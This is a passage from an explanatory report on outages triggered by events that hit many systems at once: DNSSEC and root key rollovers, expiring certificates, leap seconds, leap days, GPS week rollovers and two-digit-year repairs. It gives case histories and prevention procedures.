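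| About 19:15 | The operator removes the DS record from the root, which leaves .al unsigned. |

The operator had skipped the period in which both keys should have been available. Failures on Cloudflare's resolver then climbed as records expired from its cache and it had to check them again, as in the first half-hour of the one-hour TTL example. An engineer who tested a popular .al name at 14:20 might well have received a correct answer from cache. A validating resolver with an empty cache would have failed on the first query, so it is the one to test with, preferably on a copy of the zone before publication. The same test on a full copy of .de, with some unsigned names included, should also have exposed DENIC's bad signatures.

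The step at 17:00 looks like an attempted rollback, but it restored only half of the earlier state. Putting the old key back would have matched the DS record still in the root.

### Suspending validation

For both .de and .al, Cloudflare used a negative trust anchor, a setting that makes a resolver treat a zone as unsigned. Failures of .al names on its resolver dropped sharply afterward. According to Patch Day Alert, Cloudflare's users lost access to .de domains for 2 hours 47 minutes, and the outage lasted about three hours longer for users of other validating resolvers without such an override.

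Forged answers can get through while the setting is on. If a resolver operator is too quick to use it, an attacker could take advantage by making an attack look like a botched key rollover. Cloudflare first tried to contact the .al operator and posted a message to other DNS operators. It got no reply, partly because the .al operator's contact addresses were themselves under .al. Cloudflare turned the setting on about three hours after the chain had broken, because the failure was public and confirmed and affected all validating resolvers equally.

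Before the .al outage, users could not tell from a DNS answer that the resolver had skipped DNSSEC validation. During the outage, Cloudflare marked each affected answer with a new code for skipped validation, which Babak Farrokhi of Quad9, another public resolver, had proposed. The code helps only if programs read it. The next day, Cloudflare removed the negative trust anchor that had made its resolver skip validation for .al, but .al was still unsigned when Cloudflare published its account of the outage, so no .al domain had DNSSEC protection.

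### Replacing the root's key

The root zone has no parent to publish a fingerprint of its key, so every validating resolver keeps its own copy of the key. When the root starts signing with a new key, a resolver that does not trust that key soon cannot validate anything, and its users cannot look up any domain names. ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's naming system, could not try the new signature on 5% of resolvers, because all of them use the same root zone.

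ICANN planned to replace the root key for the first time in October 2017. Shortly before then, some resolvers had begun reporting which root keys they trusted. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) says that few resolvers sent these reports and that they were hard to interpret. Some reports listed keys that the root had never used. Others alternated between including the new key and listing only the old one, possibly because several machines shared one address. ICANN postponed the change by a year and used the time to contact software developers and resolver operators who were not ready.

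The delay was reasonable, since nobody had broken the old key and a mistake could have cut off millions of people. ICANN replaced the key on 11 October 2018. It said it knew of only two internet providers that had outages around that time, and it had not yet established the causes (quoted in APNIC Labs, 2018). This does not show that the replacement would have been safe in 2017, because some unprepared operators fixed their systems during the delay.

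For the second replacement, the new key appeared in the root zone on 11 January 2025, 21 months before its first use. Most resolvers need far less time. Under a standard called RFC 5011, a resolver that sees a new key signed by the old one for 30 days can add it to its trusted keys automatically. Wessels and Arends report that the share of reporting resolvers that trusted the new key jumped after those 30 days and passed 95% after about 500 days.

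The remaining months are for machines on which the automatic method does not work. A resolver may lack permission to save the new key to disk, or its owner may have entered the old key by hand. Other devices depend on a software update. When IANA, the part of ICANN that manages the root, announced the plan, it asked software makers to start distributing the key. ICANN (2026) then published a guide in August on how operators can check their systems and recover from a failure.

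APNIC tried to measure how many users, rather than resolvers, were ready for the new key. It used domain names that a supporting resolver will answer only if it trusts a particular key, and placed them in online advertisements so that users' browsers would look them up. In April 2026, 15 months after the new key had entered the root zone, the test detected trust in it for only about 17% of users behind validating resolvers. When APNIC added a fourth lookup as a cross-check, the figure fell to 12%, and the test clearly showed that another 7% had resolvers that did not trust the key.

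APNIC found its first result improbable. In its test, a resolver signals "no" by returning SERVFAIL, which also prompts a device to try another resolver that may give a different answer. The extra lookup probably caused more browsers to drop out before finishing. Many resolvers do not support the test. But the 95% figure did not measure users either, because a resolver on one laptop counted as much as one serving millions. In 2018 APNIC Labs had paired its forecast with a count of users behind validating resolvers, which could show afterwards how many people the change had affected.

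The root began using the new key on 11 October 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, relays ICANN's statement of 15 October that the change had gone as planned and that ICANN was assessing reports of some affected systems. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found two such cases on user forums. Mail servers running Ubuntu 22.04 or older could not look up signed domains, so messages sat undelivered. An ASUS router contained only the old key, and name lookups failed when its owner turned on validation.

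A quiet first day was weak evidence that the change had worked, because resolvers could keep the old list of root keys for up to two days. On the Monday after the change, Google's resolver was still giving out a list signed with the old key. Those copies should have expired by the time ICANN made its statement. If four in five users behind validating resolvers had lacked the new key, the failures would have been obvious, so APNIC's spring figures almost certainly greatly underestimated how many users had it.

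The old key no longer signs anything, but it remains in the root zone until ICANN revokes it on 11 January 2027. Until then, ICANN should be able to return to it, since nearly all reporting resolvers trusted it in July 2026. Revocation cannot be undone, or only with great difficulty, because resolvers that follow RFC 5011 will then discard the old key permanently. Other resolvers may keep it for years. In July 2026, about 3.5% of reporting resolvers still held the root's first key, which ICANN had revoked in 2019.

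## Certificates that expire everywhere at once

The issuer of a certificate sets its expiry date when issuing it. If a company installs the same certificate on thousands of machines, they can all fail together on that date, perhaps years later.

### What a certificate proves

When a browser opens https://example.com, it needs evidence that the server belongs to example.com. The server sends a certificate, a file that links the name to a public key. A certificate authority, an organisation that browsers trust to check this link, has signed the file. The server also proves that it holds the matching private key.

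Browsers and operating systems come with a list of roots, the top-level certificates of the authorities they trust. An authority uses its root to sign an intermediate certificate, and the intermediate to sign certificates for individual sites. The server normally sends the intermediate along with its own certificate, and the browser follows the signatures up to a root on its list.

Each certificate has a start and an end time, given to the second. The browser compares them with its own clock and rejects the certificate outside that period, as a resolver rejects an expired DNSSEC signature. An authority can also revoke a certificate early, but the browser then has to receive notice of the revocation. *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), adopted by the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on their rules, describes revocation checks as unreliable and date checks as "incredibly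 reliable".

This reliability makes a shared certificate dangerous. The canary, the control and the backup all pass every test on the certificate's last day, but a second after it expires, none of them can prove its identity to a new client. Connections already open may continue until clients have to reconnect, so the failure can look more gradual than it is.

Who can repair the failure depends on which certificate has expired:

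| Expired certificate | What fails | Who can repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Site certificate | New connections to every server that uses it | The site's operator, by installing a new one |
| Intermediate | Sites that still send it, for clients that cannot find another chain | Each site's operator, by installing the current intermediate |
| Root | Clients that depend on it and cannot find a chain to another root | Mostly the clients' owners or makers, by updating the software or its list of roots |
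| Certificate built into software or a device | Every copy that depends on it | The maker, if an update can still reach the copies |

A site certificate is usually the easiest kind of certificate to replace. ITPro's *Microsoft Exchange admin portal taken offline due to expired certificate* describes a typical case. Administrators found the portal blocked on a Sunday morning, and Microsoft installed a fix. Other kinds of certificate have caused longer outages.

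### O2 and SoftBank, 6 December 2018

Mobile operators use Ericsson's SGSN-MME program to manage data connections for phones as they move around the network. Ericsson's *Update on software issue impacting certain customers* (2018), published on the day of the outages, attributes them mainly to an expired certificate in two versions of the program. According to *O2 network outage* (2019), a report by the British regulator Ofcom, Ericsson had built the certificate into the program's code. When it expired at 4:30 a.m., O2's data services failed. The outage lasted almost 23 hours and affected all 25 million of O2's direct customers and customers of other brands on its network.

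SoftBank detected the fault in Japan at 4:39 a.m. British time. SoftBank's *Apology for Mobile Communication Service Troubles* (2018) says that all its Ericsson packet switches malfunctioned, in both Tokyo and Osaka, so having two centres did not help. Ericsson told SoftBank that operators in 11 countries had failed at the same time. OpenSignal's *Multiple operators across the globe hit simultaneously by Ericsson network outage* (2018) analysed hundreds of networks and found a sudden large drop in 4G availability only at O2, SoftBank and Vietnam's Mobifone, so the disruption elsewhere was probably smaller.

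The software had been running for nine months, far longer than any normal bake time. SoftBank recovered in under four and a half hours by returning to an older version, which presumably did not depend on the expired certificate. O2 and Ericsson needed about 12 hours to find a fix. O2 then restored service in stages to avoid overloading the network, and 4G was fully back at 3:12 the next morning.

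Ofcom decided that O2 had taken enough precautions. Nobody had told O2 about the hardcoded certificate, O2's acceptance tests were not designed to find such a fault, and Ofcom did not consider further precautions feasible. This decision seems generous, because running the software with the clock set a year ahead would probably have exposed the fault even if the testers didn't know about the certificate. But Ericsson, which had put the certificate in the software, was better placed to run that test. Ofcom now expects operators to get assurances from their suppliers about certificates in critical software.

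### Let's Encrypt's old root, September 2021

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority that issues free certificates, started with a root certificate that few devices trusted. It therefore also relied on another authority's older root, DST Root CA X3, which was due to expire on 30 September 2021. The date was public, but even specialists could overlook it. Beurdouche (2021), in *Expiration of IdenTrust "DST Root CA X3"*, warned fellow Mozilla developers only the day before, adding that his team had noticed the expiration "quite recently".

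The trouble began that same evening, when one version of an intermediate certificate called R3 expired. *Lessons From An Internet Outage* (2021), by the monitoring company Catchpoint, reports that the company received many alerts from 19:21:40 UTC. Another version of R3, issued under Let's Encrypt's own root, was still valid, but some servers were still sending the old one. Helme, in *Let's Encrypt root expiration post mortem*, blames operators who treat the intermediate as fixed configuration instead of updating it with each new site certificate. Chrome on his Windows 10 computer found the valid R3 by itself, so an operator who tested a broken site that way would have seen it working. Most affected organisations renewed their certificates and installed the intermediate that came with them.

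The root expired the next day at 14:01:15 UTC. Let's Encrypt's *DST Root CA X3 Expiration (September 2021)* had predicted that the vast majority of visitors to a typical website would notice nothing. But connections could fail in programs that used old versions of OpenSSL, a library for encrypted connections. OpenSSL 1.0.2 followed the certificate chain to the expired root and rejected it, even if the new root was also on its list of trusted roots. AOSC's *Usability Notes on Let's Encrypt's Primary Root Certificate Migration* (2021) explains how one Linux distribution avoided this by blocking the old root about three weeks before it expired, which made such programs use the new one.

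Blocking a root certificate on a few machines is easy to undo, but it doesn't reliably show what will happen when the certificate expires. OpenSSL 1.0.2 would have passed that test and then failed on the real date, because it handled a missing root better than an expired one. To reproduce the failure, a tester had to leave the old root in place and set the clock forward.

This outage ended at different times for different people, because each site's operator had to replace the old intermediate certificate, and each owner of an old program or device had to find an update or a workaround.

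### Chromecasts in 2025, Logitech in 2026

A Chromecast plugs into a television and plays video chosen on a phone. TweakTown's *Google responds to global Chromecast outage with 'don't do this' warning* explains that each one leaves the factory with a key pair and a certificate, which apps use to check that Google made the device. Apps verify that certificate using an intermediate certificate from Google. Thomson reports in The Register that the intermediate expired at 16:44 UTC on 9 March 2025, after ten years. Apps then rejected second-generation Chromecasts and the Chromecast Audio as untrusted.

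The outage was worldwide and lasted for days. On 13 March, users on Google's support forum were still complaining that they had no usable fix (Google Nest Community, 2025). Bitdefender's *Chromecast chaos* relays Google's warning against a factory reset, which might leave the owner unable to set the device up again.

McAllister (2025) says in *Addressing the Chromecast Certificate Expiration* that many makers of consumer devices issue one long-lived certificate and never replace it. He works for DigiCert, which sells certificate management, but the Chromecast case supports his claim. By the time a ten-year certificate expires, the people who chose the date may have left, and nobody will have had a reason to practise replacing it.

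Logitech had a similar failure in January 2026. PC Gamer's *An expired certificate temporarily broke the Logitech app* reports that the certificate was valid from 5 January 2021 to 6 January 2026. Two Logitech Mac apps for customising mice and keyboards used the certificate to secure communication between their own processes, and could not start after it expired. MacRumors' *Logitech Blames 'Inexcusable Mistake' After Certificate Expiry Breaks macOS Apps* (2026) reports that the built-in updater also failed, so users had to download and install the patch themselves. FutureFive New Zealand's *Logitech issues manual macOS patches after apps fail* (2026) adds that offline installers, which companies use to set up many computers, were affected too. Users who tried uninstalling the apps risked losing their settings.

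A much larger outage, at Microsoft 365 from 31 August to 3 September 2026, may be another example. Born's Tech and Windows World's *EX1464935* (2026) blamed a forgotten certificate renewal, based on error messages. According to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft 365 Down?*, Microsoft attributed the outage to an authentication configuration shared by several services, and said that some components might not have deployed to part of its infrastructure. The two accounts are compatible if a new certificate existed but had not reached every server. But Suped's *Microsoft 365 outage disrupts Exchange Online mail flow* notes that Microsoft's public summary does not mention an expired certificate.

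### A safer procedure

Engineers can choose when certificates expire and test the replacements on a few machines first.

1. Keep an inventory. It should include intermediates, roots and certificates inside purchased software, with each one's end date, location and owner. Scanning a company's websites will not reveal a certificate like Ericsson's, so the team has to ask suppliers.

2. Renew automatically and early. Sectigo's *Understanding the Risk Scale* suggests renewing a 199-day certificate at day 180, which leaves 19 days to fix a failed renewal. Renewing at two thirds of its life, around day 133, leaves 66. The automation should install the new intermediate along with the site certificate.

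3. Stagger the dates. If each group of servers has its own certificate and the end dates are several days apart, a missed renewal first takes down one group, which serves as a warning for the rest. Copying one certificate to every group removes this protection. So does an emergency replacement of all certificates on the same day, unless the team spreads out the next renewals. A root that every client shares cannot be staggered, so its replacement has to be in place well before the old one expires.

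4. Set alerts outside the renewal system. A separate program should connect as a customer would and read the date on the certificate it receives. The alert threshold has to fit the certificate's life. An alert at 30 days remaining suits a yearly certificate, but would go off during nearly half of every normal cycle for a 47-day certificate renewed at two thirds of its life.

5. Check what each running process has loaded. Many servers read the certificate only when they start, so a new file on disk may change nothing until a restart. A load balancer in front of them may have its own old copy. SSL Dragon, a certificate seller, warns that the renewal log records success in both cases. The check should compare the serial number from every server with that of the new certificate.

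6. Set the clock forward. In an isolated copy of the system, the team moves the clocks past each date in the inventory, on the clients as well as the servers, because it is the client that checks. It should also try to install an update in that state, which would have exposed Logitech's broken updater. Awkward dates deserve a test of their own, since Azure's certificate software once failed on a leap day.

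Microsoft's plan to replace the certificates behind Windows Update in 2027 is a large-scale example of early replacement. *Windows PCs missing key updates could lose security fixes in 2027* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the company is urging users to prepare, because computers without the necessary updates could stop receiving security fixes. While the old update channel still works, it has to deliver what computers need to trust the new one.

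### Shorter lifetimes

In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum voted to shorten the maximum lifetime of website certificates. Twenty-five certificate authorities voted in favour, none voted against and five abstained. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla also voted in favour. The limit had been 398 days. According to DigiCert, it falls to 200 days for certificates issued from 15 March 2026, 100 days from 15 March 2027 and 47 days from 15 March 2029.

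The Forum's main reasons concern security. A domain can change hands while its former owner still has a valid certificate, and revocation does not reliably stop that owner from using it. The Forum treats better automation as a side benefit, but it is the benefit that matters most for preventing outages.

Suppose a company has 1,000 certificates with evenly spread expiry dates and renews each one two thirds of the way through its life. If the certificates last 398 days, the company renews each one about every 265 days, or 365 ÷ 265 ≈ 1.38 times a year.

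| Maximum life | Days between renewals | Renewals a year | Days left to fix a failed renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 398 days | 265 | about 1,400 | 133 |
| 200 days | 133 | about 2,700 | 67 |
| 100 days | 67 | about 5,500 | 33 |
| 47 days | 31 | about 11,700 | 16 |

The company has to automate its 11,700 renewals because nobody will want to do them by hand, and frequent use keeps the automation working. If a firewall change blocks the renewal of a certificate with a 398-day life, the next attempt comes on average about 133 days after the change. With a 47-day life, it comes after only 16 days, when somebody may still remember the change.

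The drawback is that the company also has only 16 days to react. Suppose the renewal program stops and sends no error message. With either lifetime, 500 certificates are overdue by the time the first one expires. At 398 days, that backlog takes 133 days to build up, after which about four certificates expire each day. At 47 days, it takes 16 days, and then about 32 expire each day. A monitor that checks dates every day will catch the problem in either case. If a company relies on somebody noticing, most of the 16 days could pass while that person is on holiday.

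Outages at the certificate authority are a smaller worry. Root.cz's *Let's Encrypt pozastavil dočasně vydávání certifikátů kvůli chybě* reports that Let's Encrypt stopped issuing certificates for about two and a half hours on 8 May 2026, which hardly matters when 16 days remain before expiry. The Forum also voted to shorten how long an authority may reuse its check of who controls a domain, eventually to ten days. A company that renews every 31 days will then need a new check each time, so a DNS fault could block its renewals.

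TWCA, one of the authorities that abstained, considered the step from 100 to 47 days too drastic. In *Shorter certificates are coming*, Helme quotes its concern that sites unable to automate might abandon encryption. This is a reasonable worry for small sites on old equipment, though they have until 2029 to prepare.

Companies need to be able to replace certificates quickly because the Forum's rules already require authorities to revoke some faulty ones within 24 hours. In October 2026 GoDaddy revoked 403,643 certificates. Antipov (2026), in *403 643 сертификата — в мусор*, traces this to an error in GoDaddy's documentation and reports that browsers stopped trusting some government sites. Pingoru's *SSL Certificate for etailsolutions.com Revoked* (2026) reproduces a notice in which one affected company said that its certificate had not been compromised and that it was still arranging a replacement.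 Automation that can replace every certificate on demand helps in a mass revocation, unlike staggered end dates.

The new limits apply only to publicly trusted certificates for servers on the internet. The built-in certificates that expired at Ericsson, Google and Logitech almost certainly fell outside these rules, so manufacturers can still ship devices with a ten-year certificate and no tested way to replace it.

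## Leap seconds, leap days and GPS week rollovers

A clock event such as a leap day reaches every machine that follows the same clock at the same instant. Engineers can stagger certificate expiry dates across servers, but they can expose part of the fleet to a clock event early only by moving its clock. Otherwise, a canary that runs the day before does not test how the software behaves when the event occurs.

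### The second that computers count twice

Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the basis of civil time, runs at the pace of atomic clocks. The Earth's rotation is less regular, so the two drift apart. Discover's *Timekeepers Ditch Leap Second Over Concerns of Digital Chaos* (2026) explains that timekeepers add a leap second, usually at the end of June or December, to keep the difference within 0.9 seconds. According to International Business Times' *World's Timekeepers Vote to Scrap Leap Seconds* (2026), timekeepers have added 27 since 1972, most recently on 31 December 2016.

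On a night with a leap second, an official clock shows 23:59:60 before midnight. Most computers have no number for that second. APNIC Labs' *A Postscript to the Leap Second* points out that the Unix time standard is meant both to count seconds and to give every day exactly 86,400 of them, which is impossible when a leap second makes the day 86,401 seconds long. Linux sets its clock back one second, so it counts the last second of the day twice.

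During the leap second of 30 June 2012, the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, set its clock back but left its high-resolution timers a second ahead. Programs use these timers for short waits. A program meant to sleep for a tenth of a second before checking for work could wake immediately, so it checked again and again and used up the processor. Discover links the fault to outages at Reddit and elsewhere, and *World timekeepers approve leap hour to reduce risks to computer systems* (2026) adds LinkedIn and delayed Qantas flights. Many administrators fixed their servers by setting the clock by hand, which resynchronized the timers.

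The leap second at midnight UTC on 1 January 2017 affected Cloudflare's DNS service. Graham-Cumming explains in *How and why the leap second affected Cloudflare DNS* that the company's DNS software timed each query to its internal resolvers by subtracting the clock reading before the query from the reading after it. Because the clock went back a second, a query that started at 23:59:59.998 and took five milliseconds would appear to end at 23:59:59.003 and to have taken −995 milliseconds.

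The software kept a running average of these times for each resolver and used the averages to favour the fast ones. After a few such measurements, an average could become negative. The software later passed it to a random-number function that stops with an error when its input is negative. At its peak, the failure affected about 0.2% of DNS queries to Cloudflare. The negative averages stayed in memory after the leap second, and the last failures ended at 6:45 a.m.

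Cloudflare released the fix through a canary deployment. Engineers tried it on one machine at 00:55 and in one data centre at 01:03, then sent it to the worst-affected data centre and on to the rest. The canary was informative because every server had already gone through the leap second, so engineers could compare the repaired machine with machines that were visibly failing.

Cisco's router software had a leap-second fault that same night. In *Reviewing the 2016 Leap Second*, Strowes observes that leap seconds always bring out bugs because they trigger poorly tested code. That code runs for only one second every year or two.

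### Smearing the second

Large companies avoid the jump by smearing, which means running their clocks slightly slow until they have absorbed the extra second. Spreading one second over 24 hours slows the clocks by 1 ÷ 86,400, or about 11.6 parts per million. Ordinary computer clocks often drift by more than that, so the slowdown rarely affects software. Spreading the second over one hour would slow the clocks by 278 parts per million.

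During the smear, the company's clocks are deliberately wrong. If the smear runs from midday to midday, they are half a second behind UTC just before the leap second and half a second ahead just after it.

This does no harm as long as all the machines' clocks show the same time. Suppose a shop records an order on an unsmeared server at 23:59:59.0, and the payment arrives 0.2 seconds later on a smeared one. The smeared server stamps the payment 23:59:58.7, so the records show the customer paying before ordering. A database that keeps whichever change has the later timestamp could discard the newer change. A machine that takes its time from both kinds of server receives two times half a second apart and may jump between them.

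Two companies that both smear a leap second can still show different times if one starts the smear at midday and the other at midnight. In its *Draft Resolutions of the General Conference on Weights and Measures* (2026), the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), which produces UTC, lists such inconsistencies among the reasons for ending leap seconds. It also objects that a smeared second is no longer a standard second.

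### The end of the leap second

In 2022 the General Conference on Weights and Measures, the assembly of states that oversees BIPM, decided in *Resolution 4* to raise the 0.9-second limit by 2035. The higher limit would make leap seconds unnecessary for a long time.

The Earth's slightly faster rotation has raised the possibility of a negative leap second. Clocks would skip from 23:59:58 to 00:00:00, and a job scheduled for 23:59:59 might never run. Timekeepers have never removed a second, so the code that handles a removal has never run on a live system. A workshop of specialists in March 2025 put the chance of needing a negative leap second by 2035 at 30%. BIPM's draft compares the likely cost of preparing for one with what industry spent on the millennium bug.

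On 15 October 2026 the General Conference on Weights and Measures voted to bring the change forward. Infobae's *Quiénes son los miembros de la Conferencia General de Pesas y Medidas* (2026) reports that only Russia voted against, and that the difference between UTC and the Earth's rotation may grow to 3,600 seconds from 20 May 2027. Mediasat's *Leap seconds will be scrapped in 2027* (2026) cites an estimate that a one-hour correction will not be needed for about 3,000 years. Under the old rule, 31 December 2026 is the last usual date for a leap second, but Explaining Science's *The Quiet Demise of the Leap Second* (2026) already treats the 2016 leap second as the last.

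Ending leap seconds seems the right choice, since it removes an event that nobody can roll out in stages. But the decision also has a delayed effect. Software that assumes UTC and UT1 differ by less than 0.9 seconds will work normally on 20 May 2027 and fail only when the difference exceeds that limit, perhaps years later. For example, BIPM's *Session I of the 115th meeting* notes that some radio time stations broadcast the difference in a code that runs from −0.9 to 0.9 seconds. Some of them plan to stop sending the code once the difference passes one second, while others are updating it and have until 2040 to do so.

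### Azure, 29 February 2012

Leap days are far more familiar than leap seconds, but a programmer can still forget them by adding one to the year. Microsoft's *Summary of Windows Azure Service Disruption on Feb 29th 2012* describes how this mistake caused Azure, its cloud service, to mark healthy servers as broken:

1. Whenever a virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others) started for the first time, a program inside it called the guest agent created a certificate for receiving encrypted secrets. To make the certificate valid for a year, the agent took the current date and added one to the year. On leap day, this gave 29 February 2013, which does not exist. The certificate could not be created and the guest agent shut down.

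2. A program on the physical server, the host agent, waited 25 minutes to hear from the guest agent, then reinitialised the virtual machine and tried again.

3. After three failures on a virtual machine that had not yet run any customer's code, the host agent reported a hardware fault.

4. The Fabric Controller, which managed a cluster of about 1,000 servers, set the server aside for a person to inspect. It then recreated the server's virtual machines on other servers. Each new virtual machine needed a certificate and failed in the same way, so the next server also appeared to be broken.

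Moving virtual machines off a faulty server is sensible when one server fails, but it spreads the damage when all the servers have the same fault. Facebook's health check spread damage in a similar way when every site lost the backbone at once. To limit this in Azure, the Fabric Controller stopped moving virtual machines and alerted operators once enough servers in a cluster were marked faulty.

The bug took effect at midnight UTC, which was 4 p.m. on 28 February at Microsoft's headquarters. Virtual machines that were already running kept working because they did not need a new certificate. But many clusters were undergoing an unrelated software update that created new virtual machines. Those clusters reached the limit at 5:15 p.m., after three 25-minute waits. Developers found the bug at 6:38, and at 6:55 Microsoft stopped customers worldwide from starting or changing applications, which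 it had never done before.

Microsoft tested the repair in a test cluster and then in one production cluster before sending it everywhere. By 5:23 a.m. most clusters were accepting changes again. Seven clusters that had just started the update got a different repair, which combined the corrected guest agent with an older host agent. Engineers tried the older host agent on one server, where the virtual machines started and looked healthy. They then skipped the usual stages, which take many hours, and sent it to every server in the seven clusters at once.

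The package included a networking component for the newer version, and the two did not work together. At 2:47 a.m. every virtual machine in the seven clusters lost its network connection, including those the leap day had not harmed. Microsoft had tested the package on a single server but had not checked the network. It also sent the next repair to all seven clusters at once, but that was a more reasonable risk because their virtual machines were already cut off.

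At 4 p.m. that day, 1 March began in UTC, and even the faulty guest agent could have calculated a valid date again. Microsoft did not report all services healthy until 2:15 the next morning, because staff had to restore servers that the failed repairs had left corrupted.

A smaller failure followed on 29 February 2024, when payment software at self-service petrol pumps in New Zealand could not handle the date and drivers could not pay by card for much of the day. It was still 28 February in Europe and America. Software that uses the local date reaches the leap day one time zone at a time, which can give operators further west some hours of warning if they hear about the failure and know that they run the same software. Azure used UTC, so the leap day began on all its clusters at the same time.

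### When the GPS week returns to zero

GPS satellites broadcast the date as a week number and a time within the week. The original signal gives the week number ten bits, so it counts from 0 to 1,023 and then starts again. A full cycle lasts 1,024 weeks, or about 19.6 years. The count began on 6 January 1980 and returned to zero in August 1999 and on the night of 6–7 April 2019.

New York City's wireless network, which carried data for traffic lights and police number-plate readers, failed at the 2019 rollover and was down for days. Most receivers got through it, but some would have the same problem on another date.

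A receiver has to work out which cycle it is in. Many assume that the true date falls within the 1,024 weeks after a base date built into their firmware. For example, the base date might be 7 January 2007, in week 1,409 of the full count, which the satellites broadcast as 385 (1,409 − 1,024). The receiver then adds 1,024 to any broadcast number from 385 to 1,023, and 2,048 to any number from 0 to 384.

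| Week starting | True week | Broadcast number | Week the receiver works out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2019 | 2,047 | 1,023 | 2,047 |
| 7 April 2019 | 2,048 | 0 | 2,048 |
| 16 August 2026 | 2,432 | 384 | 2,432 |
| 23 August 2026 | 2,433 | 385 | 1,409 (7 January 2007) |

This receiver works through the public rollover but fails seven years later, on a date that appears in no public calendar. Other receivers fail on different dates, depending on their base dates. The owner can find the date only by asking the manufacturer or testing.

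A wrong assumption about leap seconds can cause the same jump. In October 2021, some versions of gpsd, a program that passes GPS data to other software, set the date back 1,024 weeks to March 2002. They checked the date against the number of leap seconds so far, and the programmer had expected another leap second by then. None had been added, so the check rejected the correct date.

Newer GPS signals use a 13-bit week number, which rolls over about every 157 years, but only receivers that read those signals benefit. For other receivers, the broadcast week number next rolls over in November 2038, ten months after the Year 2038 problem in Unix clocks.

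### Preparing for a known date

A team can do most of the work well before the date.

1. Search for date logic. Useful things to look for are code that adds one to a year, assumes 365 days or 86,400 seconds, or subtracts one clock reading from another. Microsoft reviewed its code for such mistakes after the outage and improved the tools that detect them. For purchased equipment, the team has to ask the supplier, including for the base date of every GPS receiver.

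2. Run a copy of the system with its clock set forward. The copy should start before the event and run through it, since a jump straight to 1 March would skip the leap day. During the run, the team should start new machines, restart old ones and renew certificates. Azure's running machines would have passed a test that left them alone. For leap years, the test should also cover 31 December, the 366th day, when some of Microsoft's Zune music players froze in 2008.

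3. Use a monotonic clock for durations. This is a counter that never goes backwards, whatever happens to the displayed time. The Go language, in which Cloudflare had written its DNS software, did not offer programmers one at the time but added it later in 2017. Leap seconds may be ending, but clocks also go back when someone corrects them.

4. If there is a leap second, smear it on every machine in the same way, and check what outside time servers do.

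5. Freeze other changes. In 2012, the clusters in the middle of an update failed first, and those that had just started it were the hardest to repair. A freeze does have a cost: the bug spread more slowly through the other clusters, and it was the alarms from the updating ones that alerted staff.

6. Have engineers on duty at the hour itself, which may be an awkward one, such as midnight UTC on New Year's Eve. They should carry out the main operations by hand instead of waiting for alarms. Trying to start one virtual machine at 4:01 p.m. could have exposed Azure's problem more than an hour before the alarms did.

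### What clock-forward tests miss

A test copy with its clock set forward usually depends on outside services, such as a payment company or a login provider, whose clocks still show today's date. These services may reject requests dated in the future, so the team replaces them with simulated versions, and the test doesn't cover how the real services will handle the date.

GPS receivers take their date from the satellites, so changing a server's clock does not test them. The team needs a simulator that broadcasts a later week number.

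The load during a test also matters, because Cloudflare's fault occurred only if queries were in progress when the clock went back. Most queries took only a few milliseconds, so an idle copy could easily pass. A test on a single server would have shown Azure's failed certificate but could not have shown the fault spreading from server to server.

Leap seconds are especially hard to simulate because setting the clock by hand does not run the same code as a real leap second. To test that code, the team has to send the machine the leap-second announcement that a time server would send. In 2012, setting the clock by hand fixed the Linux fault, so a tester who simulated the leap second that way would have seen nothing wrong.

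## The Year 2000 repairs and the Year 2038 problem

Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars preparing their computers for 1 January 2000, and very little went wrong. People still disagree about whether the work prevented serious failures or was mostly wasted. There is a similar date limit in January 2038, and some software has already run into it.

### The two-digit year

Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s often stored only the last two digits of a year, because memory was expensive and they did not expect their programs to last until 2000. This worked as long as every date fell in the 1900s. But to find the length of a loan from 1998 to 2001, such a program would subtract 98 from 01 and get −97 years instead of 3. It might then stop with an error or charge the wrong interest.

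There were three main ways to repair such a program.

Widening the field means storing the year as 1998 instead of 98. A four-digit year is unambiguous and will work for thousands of years, but every program that reads the data has to change at the same time. If each record in a file has a six-digit date followed by an amount, and the date grows to eight digits, a program that still expects six will read the last two as the beginning of the amount.

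Windowing keeps the two digits and adds a rule for guessing the century. With a pivot year of 20, the program reads 00–19 as 2000–2019 and 20–99 as 1920–1999. The loan then runs from 1998 to 2001, and nobody has to convert stored data. The rule stops working in 2020 unless the programmer lets the pivot move forward each year. Even a moving window covers only 100 years, and some people are older than that. A kindergarten in Oslo offered a place to a 105-year-old woman because the population register showed only the last two digits of her birth year.

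Encapsulation changes neither the program nor its data. A small second program subtracts 28 years from every date going in and adds 28 to every date coming out, so the original program treats the loan as running from 1970 to 1973. The shift is usually 28 years because weekdays and leap years then match. For example, 1972 and 2000 were both leap years that began on a Saturday. This repair stops working on 1 January 2028, when the shifted year becomes 2000 and the program receives 00 again.

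On 31 December 2000, the computers on Norwegian State Railways' 29 new Signatur trains rejected the date. Engineers got the trains running by setting the computers' clocks back a month.

### January 2020

By one estimate, 80% of the repairs used windowing, though counting them would have been difficult. Teams expected to replace the old programs before the window ran out. A program with a pivot of 20 would have passed every test in 1999 unless someone set the clock to 2020.

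In January 2020, some utility companies printed bills dated 1920, which is the error an expired window produces. *The Pull of the Present* (2020) quotes a New Scientist report that thousands of cash registers from the Polish company Novitus could not print receipts because of a clock fault. An expired window could also explain this failure, but the failure alone does not prove that it was the cause.

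Other failures that week had different causes. The wrestling game WWE 2K20 stopped working at midnight on 1 January, but it was released in 2019, so an old Year 2000 repair is unlikely to be the cause. Splunk, whose software searches computer logs, warned customers that unpatched copies recognised two-digit years only up to 19. The company was founded in 2003, so its programmers introduced this two-digit-year fault after the Year 2000 repairs.

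New York's parking meters often appear on lists of windowing failures, probably wrongly. Their failure looks more like a forgotten expiry date, as with a certificate. Tom's Hardware's *Y2K20?* (2020) blames an anti-fraud setting that the company operating the meters had not updated. Sophos' *Is the Y2K bug alive after all* (2020) quotes the city as saying that the card payment software was configured to end on 1 January 2020. It also points out that card payments stopped on 2 January, whereas a century error should have appeared on New Year's Day.

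### How organisations prepared, and what it cost

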